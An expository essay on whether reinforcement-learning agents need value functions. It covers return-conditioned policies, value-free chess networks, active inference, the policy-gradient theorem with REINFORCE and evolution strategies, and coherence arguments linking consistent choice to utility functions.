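Every run that earned 5 had gambled, so the model gambles when we ask it for 5, and earns 1.5 on average. It also gambles when we ask for 0. When we ask for 2, it plays safe and earns 2. The model has learned which actions preceded a given return, but we need to know what return each action tends to produce.

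The user can avoid the problem by asking for a return of 2, but this requires knowing that 2 is the most the agent can reliably get, which is the value of B. Developers could instead label each action with the average return that followed it in similar situations. The gambles would then be labeled 1.5, so asking for the highest label in the data would mean asking for 2. But those labels would be value estimates, which are part of what the method was supposed to avoid.

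The model also has difficulty combining parts of different runs. Suppose every recorded run that waited in A went on to gamble, and all the safe choices came from runs that started in B. The model then has no example of a run from A that earned 2. Q-learning would still find the right answer, because it updates the estimate for waiting using the best estimate in B, whichever run that came from.

### Three ways to play chess without search

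Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested values against imitation more directly. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. They then trained the same kind of transformer to predict one of three things:

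- **Action values.** The network takes a position and a move and predicts the chance of winning. The agent tries every legal move and plays the highest-rated one.
- **State values.** The network rates a position. The agent rates the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for its opponent.
- **Expert moves.** The network predicts Stockfish's top choice, and the agent plays the move with the highest probability.

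None of these agents builds a search tree, although the state-value agent looks one move ahead, which requires the rules. The comparison used small networks with 9 million parameters.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Expert moves | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

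A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many action values as best moves for training. When each network trained on 40 million examples, the two value-based agents were about equally strong. Both were still rated roughly 250 Elo points above the clone, a lead that corresponds to scoring about 81 per cent in a match against it.

The clone's examples contained less information, so this doesn't show that a policy has to be weaker. If three moves give winning chances of 71, 70 and 5 per cent, the clone learns only that the first is right, and its training treats the other two as equally wrong. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would close if the clone learned from a full distribution over moves, but they didn't test this.

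Training targets can be richer than the next move without including values. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess model that learns to predict the next move and the moves and positions that follow it. This model kept improving with more layers and more data. A transformer trained only on the next move stopped improving at two layers when it had 10,000 games and at four layers when it had 100,000.

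Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, with 270 million parameters, predicted action values. It solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Two years later, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reported a policy that beat it without comparing any values. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, using the distribution of moves that Leela's search had explored as labels. The policy was rated 2,374 and needed 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the older network. The newer network also had a better architecture and different training data, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the richer move labels.

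Networks like Leela's have a policy output and a value output, so researchers can make the same network play in both ways.

| Network | Elo, most probable move | Elo, best value after each legal move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 |
| Leela, T82 network | 2,292 | 2,418 |
| Leela, older convolutional network | 2,096 | 2,168 |
| Chessformer | 2,374 | 2,466 |

Choosing by value was stronger than choosing by policy every time, by 72 to 215 rating points. But it takes about 20 times as much computation, and it benefits from looking at the positions one move later. The extra computation might be better used for search. In Ruoss and colleagues' timings, Leela's T82 network took 4.3 milliseconds to choose a move by policy. Choosing by value took 117 milliseconds because the program rated the moves one after another. A search with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and reached a rating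 of 2,858.

The policies in this table, like AlphaGo Zero's bare network, all learned from search that used value estimates. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this training for Leela. The comparison therefore covers only how a trained agent plays.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer policy by letting it play against itself without search. They used the value output to judge moves during training, but the finished agent played from its policy alone. After 2,000 training steps, their best version had gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. In 71 per cent of the puzzles the original network failed, the winning move was its second choice.

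A version trained on puzzles alone raised the puzzle score from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lost 258 Elo points in actual play. Puzzle scores like those in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison are therefore a poor measure of playing strength.

### Knowing which action is better without knowing by how much

An agent can derive the best policy from the action values, but as the two-state task showed, it can't recover the values from the policy. Fox and Loewenstein note that it is often much easier to find out which action is better than by how much.

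Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare the optimal policy with the optimal action values by how complex a circuit or neural network must be to represent each. They show that when there are few enough actions to compare, the policy is never much harder to represent than the values, and they construct tasks in which it is much easier.

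One of these tasks uses a circuit of logic gates. Suppose the circuit has four gates:

1. Gate 1 always outputs 1.
2. Gate 2 always outputs 0.
3. Gate 3 outputs the opposite of gate 2.
4. Gate 4, the final output, is 1 only if gates 1 and 3 are both 1.

The state consists of the circuit and a list of the gates' outputs, all initially unknown. At each step, the agent names a gate. If the inputs to that gate are known, the environment computes the gate's output and adds it to the list. The agent has five steps and receives a reward of 1 at each step that begins with the final output known to be 1.

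One optimal policy here is simply to name any unfinished gate whose inputs are known. The agent can go through gates 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, find that the output is 1 and earn a reward of 1 on the fifth step. Now suppose gate 1 always outputs 0 instead. The agent can take the same actions but earns nothing, so the value of the starting state drops from 1 to 0 even though the policy hasn't changed.

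To predict the value at the start, the agent would have to work out the output of the whole circuit. The policy doesn't have to, because the environment evaluates one gate at a time as the agent acts. In a large circuit, this calculation may be a long chain in which each gate depends on the one before, and computer scientists widely believe that no parallel method can shorten all such chains very much. A neural network with a fixed number of layers can only do a fixed number of steps in sequence. If that belief is right, such a network, at a reasonable size, can represent the optimal policy for these tasks but not the optimal values. The result also covers transformers that answer in one pass, and *Bringing Value Models Back* uses it to help explain why critics for language models are hard to train.

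The advantage disappears when the right choice depends on the value itself. In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the agent gets a logical formula and can either give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or try to set the variables so that the formula is true. It earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The correct first action depends on whether any setting works, which is a hard (NP-complete) problem. The agent must know whether trying is worth more than 0.5, so the policy is as hard to represent as the value.

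Feng and Zhong also fitted networks of various sizes to data from four simulated robots. In every case, the error was larger for the values than for the policy. This is weaker evidence than the proofs because they used a trained agent's policy and values as stand-ins for the optimal ones, but it suggests that the gap isn't limited to artificial problems about circuits.

Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, found that an agent can usually choose well among placements without knowing a good evaluation function. Often one placement is at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one. For example, it might leave fewer holes and be equal on everything else. The agent can then reject the worse placement if it knows that holes are bad, even if it doesn't know how bad. This rule, called *simple dominance*, cuts the median number of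 candidate placements from 17 to 3.

A stronger rule, *cumulative dominance*, also uses the features' order of importance. Suppose one placement creates a hole and another creates a well, and they are otherwise the same. Simple dominance can't separate them, but if a hole is at least as bad as a well, the agent can choose the well. Applying this rule to all the features brings the median number of remaining placements down to 1, so in at least half of the decisions the agent has only one option left. Somebody still has to supply useful features and rank them, and the remaining placement is the best only according to weighted sums of those features. A different scoring system, such as one with large bonuses for clearing four lines at once, might make the decisions harder.

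### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, a theory that he claims needs no value function. In this theory, an agent has a model of the world and tries to minimise its *free energy*, which is roughly a measure of how badly its observations fit the model. It can do this by changing the model or by acting to change what it observes. For instance, an agent that expects to be warm can reduce the mismatch by moving towards a fire.

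Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel applied this idea to the mountain-car problem in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009). In this standard test, a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Their agents showed the kind of behaviour that reinforcement learning produces, and the researchers write that they did not need "the notion of reward, value or utility". Friston, Adams and Montague developed the argument in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012), where they replaced the agent's cost function with prior beliefs about what it will observe.

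Minimising the free energy of current observations isn't enough for an agent that plans, because it has to rate futures that haven't happened yet. Later versions of the theory do this with *expected free energy*. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes it as

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau > t} \mathbb{E}_{q(s_\tau, o_\tau \mid \pi)}\bigl[\ln q(s_\tau \mid \pi) - \ln p(s_\tau, o_\tau)\bigr]$$

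Here $\pi$ is a plan, $s_\tau$ is the hidden state of the world at a future time $\tau$, and $o_\tau$ is what the agent will observe then. The distribution $q$ describes what the agent predicts will happen under the plan, and $p$ includes its preferences as high probabilities for the observations it wants. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest $G$.

We can split $p(s,o)$ into $p(o)$ and $p(s \mid o)$, and use the agent's updated beliefs $q(s \mid o, \pi)$ for the second factor. For each future step, this gives

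$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln q(s \mid \pi)\bigr]$$

The first term is low when the agent expects observations it prefers, and the second is low when it expects to learn a lot about the hidden state.

We can try this on the choice in B. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a way to turn rewards into preferences, $p(o) \propto e^{R(o)}$. For payments of 0, 2 and 5, the preferred probabilities are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947. The first term is then 3.06 for the safe option and 3.56 for the gamble. The difference of 0.5 matches the gap between their ordinary values of 2 and 1.5, because the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the expected reward, with its sign reversed, plus a constant.

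The information term can change the choice. Suppose the agent's model treats the result of the gamble as a hidden fact that the payment will reveal, like a card lying face down. The expected information gain is then 0.61, which lowers the gamble's total to 2.94. The safe option reveals nothing and stays at 3.06, so the agent gambles. An ordinary reward-maximiser would place no value on this information, because the task is over by the time it could use it. If the model instead treats the result as random noise, the gamble reveals nothing about a hidden state and the agent takes the safe option.

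The agent also plays safe if its preferences are stronger. With $p(o) \propto e^{2R(o)}$, the gap in the first term doubles to 1, which outweighs the information gain. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves more generally that, if the agent's inferences are exact, minimising expected free energy also maximises reward as preferences become infinitely strong. The standard scheme guarantees this only one step ahead, but a recursive scheme that accounts for the agent's later choices guarantees it over any finite number of steps.

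Expected free energy serves as a value function because the agent computes it for each option as a forecast of how well things will go, then picks the best option. Much of the active-inference literature accepts this. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) identifies the value function with expected free energy summed over time, and *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes negative expected free energy as taking the place of action values. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), removing the information terms leaves expected utility. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists familiar methods for computing expected free energy, including tree search and dynamic programming.

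Expected free energy differs from the usual value function because of its information term. Ordinary expected return adds up the reward in each situation, weighted by how often the policy leads there. The information term depends on the agent's predictions as a whole, so a fixed reward for each situation generally can't reproduce it. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that minimising expected free energy belongs to a broader class of problems, in which the objective is a convex function and need not be a weighted sum of fixed rewards. The information term can also be analysed as part of the reward if the agent's beliefs are treated as the state, as in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024). Wei finds that such an agent approximates the best reinforcement-learning policy under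 uncertainty.

The free-energy principle does not require an agent to use expected free energy as its objective. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that the usual expression for expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy, the quantity in the original theory. Researchers generally adopt it because it combines preferences and information gain in a natural way. That may be a good reason to use it, but they are still choosing what the agent optimises, much as they would by choosing a reward function.

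The claim to do without value fits the 2009 agents better, since they respond to a mismatch between their current observations and their expectations and don't compare forecasts of different plans. They still need goals, which are built into those expectations. But *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) notes that most practical active-inference agents rely on a learned model of the world and often on explicit lookahead. Some developers avoid the computation lookahead requires by training a policy network to output the action with the lowest expected free energy ($G$), a method known as deep active inference. Once trained, the network can choose an action from observations without computing $G$.

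## Whether learning needs value estimates even when acting does not

Deep active inference still uses $G$ to train the policy network, but some reinforcement-learning algorithms store no value estimates even during training. These *policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. The formula for that direction contains $Q$, and researchers disagree about whether following it requires a value estimate.

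### The policy-gradient theorem

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return from the starting state. The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how much the expected return changes with a small change in each parameter. To derive it, we start from the fact that a state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

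Changing the parameters affects this average in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the actions, and it changes what those actions are worth, because the agent will also behave differently later. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \bigl[\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

An action's value is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The parameters don't affect the reward or the environment's response, so only the next state's value contributes to the second term:

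$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla V(s')$$

This is the original problem again, one step later. We can split $\nabla V(s')$ into the same two terms, and so on for every later step. The first terms add up to the policy-gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted.

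We can check the formula on the two-state task. If the agent chooses each action half the time in both states, B is worth 1.75, so waiting in A is worth $0.9 \times 1.75 = 1.575$, and taking the money is worth 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from taking to waiting adds $0.01 \times 0.575$, or about 0.006, to the expected return. The agent reaches B half the time, one step later, so $d(B) = 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Moving one percentage point from the gamble to the safe option adds $0.01 \times 0.45 \times 0.5$, or about 0.002.

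Changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches, usually in ways the agent doesn't know. Yet the formula contains no derivative of $d$, as Sutton, McAllester and colleagues stress in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, where they prove the theorem in this form. So a learner can estimate the gradient from its own experience, without a model of the environment, if it has something to use in place of $Q$.

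### REINFORCE and baselines

Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm puts the observed return there. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is an average of $Q(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the states and actions the agent encounters. After a run, REINFORCE makes this update for each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A single return can be far from $Q$, but the average return after an action is exactly $Q$, so the updates point in the right direction on average. (With discounting, the exact gradient also shrinks the updates for later steps, which many implementations ignore.)

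The returns vary a lot, and subtracting a *baseline* $b(s)$ from each one can reduce the resulting noise. This doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The natural baseline is the value of the state, because subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage. In B, the baseline is 1.75 under the 50/50 policy. Without a baseline, each update to a softmax policy raises or lowers the score of "safe" by half of the return. With one, the change is half of the difference between the return and the baseline. The table leaves out the step size.

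| What happens in B | Probability | Return | Return minus baseline | Change to "safe" score, no baseline | Change with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 2 | +0.25 | +1 | +0.125 |
| Gamble, win | 0.15 | 5 | +3.25 | −2.5 | −1.625 |
| Gamble, lose | 0.35 | 0 | −1.75 | 0 | +0.875 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

When the agent gambles, the return minus the baseline averages −0.25, so on average the updates make gambling less likely. The average change to the "safe" score is the same with or without the baseline, but the baseline cuts its variance from 1.42 to 0.66. The reduction would be far greater if every payment in B were 100 higher, because without a baseline each update would move the score by about 50 in one direction or the other, while the average change stayed at 0.125.

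A baseline shifts $Q$ by the same amount for every action in a state and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the learner needs only the differences between action values. Sutton and colleagues likewise note that learned estimates need to get the relative values of actions right in each state, but not the absolute values.

The learner can't replace the return with the immediate reward, though. If immediate rewards multiplied the updates in A, the agent would learn to take the money, because every run in which it did so would make taking more likely, and waiting would never receive any credit.

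### Does a sampled return count as a value?

Fox and Loewenstein use the theorem to argue that REINFORCE needs value to learn, because it uses the return in place of $Q$. They compare it with Q-learning, which derives a policy from its stored values each time it acts. Nobody calls Q-learning "policy-free", so they see no reason to call REINFORCE value-free. In their view, both methods alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, but REINFORCE stores the policy instead of the values.

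Fox and Loewenstein argue that the need for value comes from the objective. The expected return from the start is by definition the value of the starting state, so an agent that maximises it is maximising a value, whichever algorithm it uses. Textbook notation supports this. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces policy optimisation as an alternative to learning a value function, then writes the quantity to optimise as $V^\pi$. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that researchers who want to remove value from their models of behaviour should question the objective, because switching algorithms won't remove value.

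Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue the opposite in *Value-free reinforcement learning*. They say that policy-gradient models learn "without the intermediate step of value-learning" and offer a simpler account of how people and animals learn to act. Some behavioural evidence favours such models. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a REINFORCE-type model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model did.

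The two sides disagree about whether using a return is enough to count as representing value, and the gamble in B suggests that it isn't. After gambling, the learner receives a return of 5 or 0. It never holds the gamble's value, which is the average return of 1.5. That average matters only because many noisy updates accumulate in the policy's parameters, which come to record that safe is the better action. Likewise, a single coin toss, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is an unbiased estimate of the probability of heads, but we wouldn't normally say that someone who writes down one toss has represented that probability.

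Returns and values differ more in language models. Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, every token in the answer gets the same return. If a proof begins well and fails in its last line, REINFORCE assigns 0 to both the good opening and the mistake. A value function would assign a high probability of success at the opening and a lower one after the mistake.

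Plain REINFORCE therefore learns without a value function in the ordinary sense of a prediction of the return. Fox and Loewenstein are right that it still needs a measure of how well things went, and that the immediate reward isn't enough. Their objection is stronger when a model includes a baseline, because the learner has to store that baseline. According to a review of *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, the paper's simulations keep a running average of value for each target. This average is a small value function, even though the model is a policy-gradient model.

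### Learning without a return for each action

A learner can avoid computing a separate return for each action by keeping an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of the $\nabla\log\pi$ terms for the actions taken so far. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner multiplies the trace by it and adds the result to the parameters. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011; first published in 2001) analyses a version in which the existing trace shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

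Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the agent waits in A, then plays safe in B. Waiting adds a term to the trace but earns no reward, so the parameters don't change. When the reward of 2 arrives, the trace contains 0.9 times the term for waiting plus the term for playing safe. Multiplying by 2 gives waiting a weight of 1.8 and playing safe a weight of 2. These weights are the returns from A and B, so the update is the same one REINFORCE would make. The learner made it using only immediate rewards, without computing a return.

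In a footnote, Fox and Loewenstein accept that value isn't directly represented in traces, but argue that a mathematical transformation can recover it. That is easy in a two-step example, but in a long run, hundreds of actions may add to the same few parameters, and nobody could recover each action's return from the sum.

Traces also weaken their objection that policy-gradient models require the agent to store whole trajectories, whereas a value-based learner can update after each step and then forget it. Baxter and Bartlett's method stores only about twice as many numbers as the policy has parameters, however long the run is. That is very little for a small policy, but for a language model with billions of parameters it is far more than a transcript of the run would take up.

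Evolution strategies give up on assigning credit to individual actions altogether. The learner makes many copies of the policy, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and runs every copy through the whole task. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that came with high scores:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise direction for copy $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $F_i$ is the total reward from that copy's run. The learner doesn't record which actions earned that reward. In the two-state task, copies that are more likely to wait and play safe score higher on average, so the updates tend to move the parameters towards that behaviour.

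Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the method in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. On most Atari games it matched the final performance of A3C, which trains its policy with a critic, but it needed 3 to 10 times as much data. For a given amount of data, it needed roughly a third of the computation, partly because it had no value function to train. Sutskever was one of the researchers. These figures give some idea of what his "just more slowly" can mean, though the two methods differ in more than the value function.

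Evolution strategies have an advantage on long tasks. The variance of REINFORCE's gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps if the steps' contributions are uncorrelated, and Jang says it grows with the square of that number in the worst case. The corresponding term for evolution strategies doesn't depend on the number of steps, because the learner adds noise once per run rather than once per action. Salimans and colleagues recommend the method when tasks are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates are available.

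In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters by testing copies with random changes to their parameters, an approach many researchers had thought hopeless for models of that size. They found that it tolerated delayed rewards better than established reinforcement-learning methods. In a typical update, as described in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the learner subtracts the average score of all the copies from each copy's score. This average serves as a baseline, but the learner computes it afresh each time and doesn't have to predict anything.

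Each $F_i$ is a one-sample estimate of how much reward a policy will get from the start, so evolution strategies also use value by Fox and Loewenstein's standard. But that standard covers any method that favors policies with better results. Under that standard, the claim that learning needs value is true by definition and gives a designer no reason to build a value estimate.

### Objectives that break the Bellman equation

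Learning can continue even when the quantities it uses do not obey the Bellman equation, though a stricter definition would not call those quantities "values".

As we saw earlier, an agent that cares about the square of its total payment should gamble in B if it arrives there with nothing. If it has already collected 10, the safe option gives $12^2 = 144$ and the gamble averages $0.3 \times 15^2 + 0.7 \times 10^2 = 137.5$, so it should take the safe option. The best action in B depends on what the agent has already collected, so no single pair of action values for B can be right in both cases.

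Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for tasks of fixed length without discounting, the only continuous objectives that step-by-step Bellman updates can exactly optimise are the average return and the average of $e^{\lambda G}$, where $G$ is the total reward and $\lambda$ sets the attitude to risk. The exponential works because reward already collected multiplies every option's score by the same factor and so can't change their order. The updates can't exactly optimise other common measures of risk, such as the average of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. The standard fix is to add the reward collected so far to the state, which restores the recursion but requires much more computation.

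REINFORCE can train on the squared total without this repair. It treats the square as a single reward at the end of the run and multiplies every update by it. Money collected before an action can no longer be left out of that action's update, because it now affects how much the action is worth. But even with REINFORCE, the policy has to use one compromise for B unless its input includes the amount already collected.

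If discounting isn't exponential, the value an agent gives a state on arrival can differ from the value it needed for planning. Suppose a reward counts for $1/(1+k)$ of its size after a delay of $k$ steps, and the agent can have 10 now or 16 one step later. It prefers the 10, since the 16 counts as only 8. But one step earlier, the 10 would have counted as 5 and the 16 as 5.33, so the agent would have planned to wait. A learner that scores complete runs from the start can still find the plan that is best as judged from there, although the agent would prefer to abandon it halfway.

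When an agent can't fully observe its state, it may do best by acting randomly. For example, an agent with no memory might have to escape from either of two rooms that look identical, one with its exit on the left and the other with its exit on the right. If it always goes left, it never gets out of the second room. If it picks left or right with equal probability on each try, it needs two tries on average in either room. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can't do this, but a policy-gradient method can learn the 50/50 policy directly. Baxter and Bartlett designed their algorithm for this kind of problem, and it doesn't require access to the agent's true state.

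Some objectives don't score individual runs at all. An agent exploring a building might aim to spread its time evenly over the rooms, so the benefit of entering a room depends on how often the policy already goes there. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang et al., 2020) shows that the Bellman equation doesn't hold for such objectives but that they still have a policy gradient, and *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) derives a simpler form of that gradient. We can still compute ordinary values for any one policy by rewarding each room according to how much one more visit would help. But when the policy changes, so do the rewards, and the old values no longer apply.

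### What a stored value function buys

Learning is possible without a stored value function, but having one can make learning more efficient. Besides supplying a baseline, a critic can replace the return from the next state onward with an estimate. The learner then multiplies each update by the temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which it can compute as soon as it reaches the next state.

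If a critic has learned the correct values for the 50/50 policy, 1.75 for B and about 1.29 for A, then the error when the agent waits and arrives in B is $0.9 \times 1.75 - 1.29$, or about 0.29. The learner can use this error to make waiting more likely immediately, before anything has happened in B, and then discard the step. REINFORCE with the same baseline has to store the step until the run ends. Its signal for waiting is then 0.51 if the agent played safe, 3.21 if it won the gamble, or −1.29 if it lost. These signals also average about 0.29, but the learner needs many runs to estimate that average well. In a task that never ends, REINFORCE never gets a complete return.

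Relying on the critic's estimates also introduces bias. If the critic wrongly estimates B's value as 1, and A's as 0.95 to match, the error for waiting is $0.9 - 0.95 = -0.05$. The learner then discourages waiting every time, and more runs don't help until the critic improves. If the same wrong number were used only as a baseline, the real returns would still move the average update in the right direction. Baxter and Bartlett's fading trace reduces variance without a critic, but it can also introduce bias. It gives less credit to earlier actions, which biases the gradient when an action's effects outlast the trace.

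Sutton and colleagues found a case in which a learned value function, or critic, can replace $Q$ without biasing the gradient. The critic's form must match the policy in a particular way, and the learner must have finished fitting the critic to the current policy. The critic's remaining errors then cancel out of the gradient. They also report a suggestion from John Tsitsiklis that only a critic linear in certain features of the policy may meet the requirement on form.

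The same paper describes REINFORCE as much slower than methods with value functions and says that learning a value function "appears to be essential for rapid learning". That was the common experience in 1999, but the paper contains no experiments, and its theorems prove that learning converges, not how fast. How much a value function speeds up learning depends on how noisy the returns are, how easily the learner can collect more of them, and how accurately it can estimate the value function.

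## Whether consistent choice implies a utility function

Some researchers argue that an agent can have a utility function even if nobody built one into it. They say that any agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. Their argument rests largely on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

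### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns an agent that chooses between *lotteries*, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. There are four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
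- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10 per cent chance of X to a 10 per cent chance of Y when the other 90 per cent is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

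$$X \succsim Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as, for this agent". Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the choices unchanged.

We can recover the utilities by asking about gambles. In state B of the two-state task, the possible payments are 0, 2 and 5. We set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(5) = 1$, then find the chance of winning 5 that the agent likes as much as a sure 2. If that chance is 40 per cent, then $u(2) = 0.4$. The gamble in B offers only a 30 per cent chance of 5, so this agent takes the sure 2. Someone who values a payment by its square would be indifferent at 16 per cent, because 4 is 16 per cent of 25. For that person $u(2) = 0.16$, so they would take the gamble.

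In both cases we work out the numbers from the choices. The theorem therefore proves that we can describe a consistent chooser as maximising expected utility, but not that the chooser computes expected utility.

An agent still has a practical reason to compute expected utility. Three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries, so no agent could store a separate answer for every pair. An agent can instead store three utilities and compare any two lotteries by averaging the utilities, weighted by each lottery's probabilities. But an agent that faces only a few kinds of choice doesn't need such a general method.

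### Money pumps

The usual defence of the axioms is that agents who violate them can lose things they want and get nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, makes this case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) using the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

Suppose the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and $10, and will pay a cent for any swap to a topping they prefer. They pay a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and $9.97. After 100 rounds they have the same slice and $7. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The diner has followed a *dominated strategy*, since refusing every trade would have left them with the same pizza and more money.

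Yudkowsky's other main example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and would save three lives each. Moving the money would save 29 more lives. Leaving aside purchases too large for the budget, an administrator who has made every such improvement must be acting as if a life had a consistent price in dollars. Yudkowsky says the administrator need not have this price in mind. The administrator might consider it taboo to price a life, and rearrange the spending until no change would save more lives.

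Yudkowsky also expects the argument to apply to advanced AI. Perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, so a real machine would make some inconsistent choices. But if people can't find the inconsistencies in a system much more capable than they are, they may have to treat it as coherent.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. For any agent, we can define a utility function over complete histories of what it observed and did. The function assigns 1 to every history in which every action follows the agent's rule, and 0 to every other history. The agent always gets 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility.

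The diner's choices also maximize a utility function, one that assigns 1 to histories that include going round in circles and 0 to the rest, even though the diner loses 3 cents a round. A similar function can be written for a robot that only twitches. Shah concludes that coherence alone can't show that an AI system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. We need a further reason to think that its preferences are about how the world ends up.

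The constructed utility function is also useless for prediction, because we have to know everything the agent would do before we can write it down. A utility function is informative only when we restrict what it can depend on. If it can depend only on the topping and money the diner ends up with, no utility function fits the diner's choices.

But that restriction can be wrong. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly them somewhere and later back home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but hasn't been foolish, because they paid for the trip itself. Grace grants that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

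Training can supply the missing assumption. If developers reward a system only for the final result, training will tend to remove behaviour that goes in circles and wastes resources. Shah accepts arguments of this kind, but they are about how people build AI, and their strength depends on what developers reward.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He examined the theorems that many writers on AI had cited as proof that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk pursuing dominated strategies, and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies, and the theorems that do either concern only beliefs or assume Completeness.

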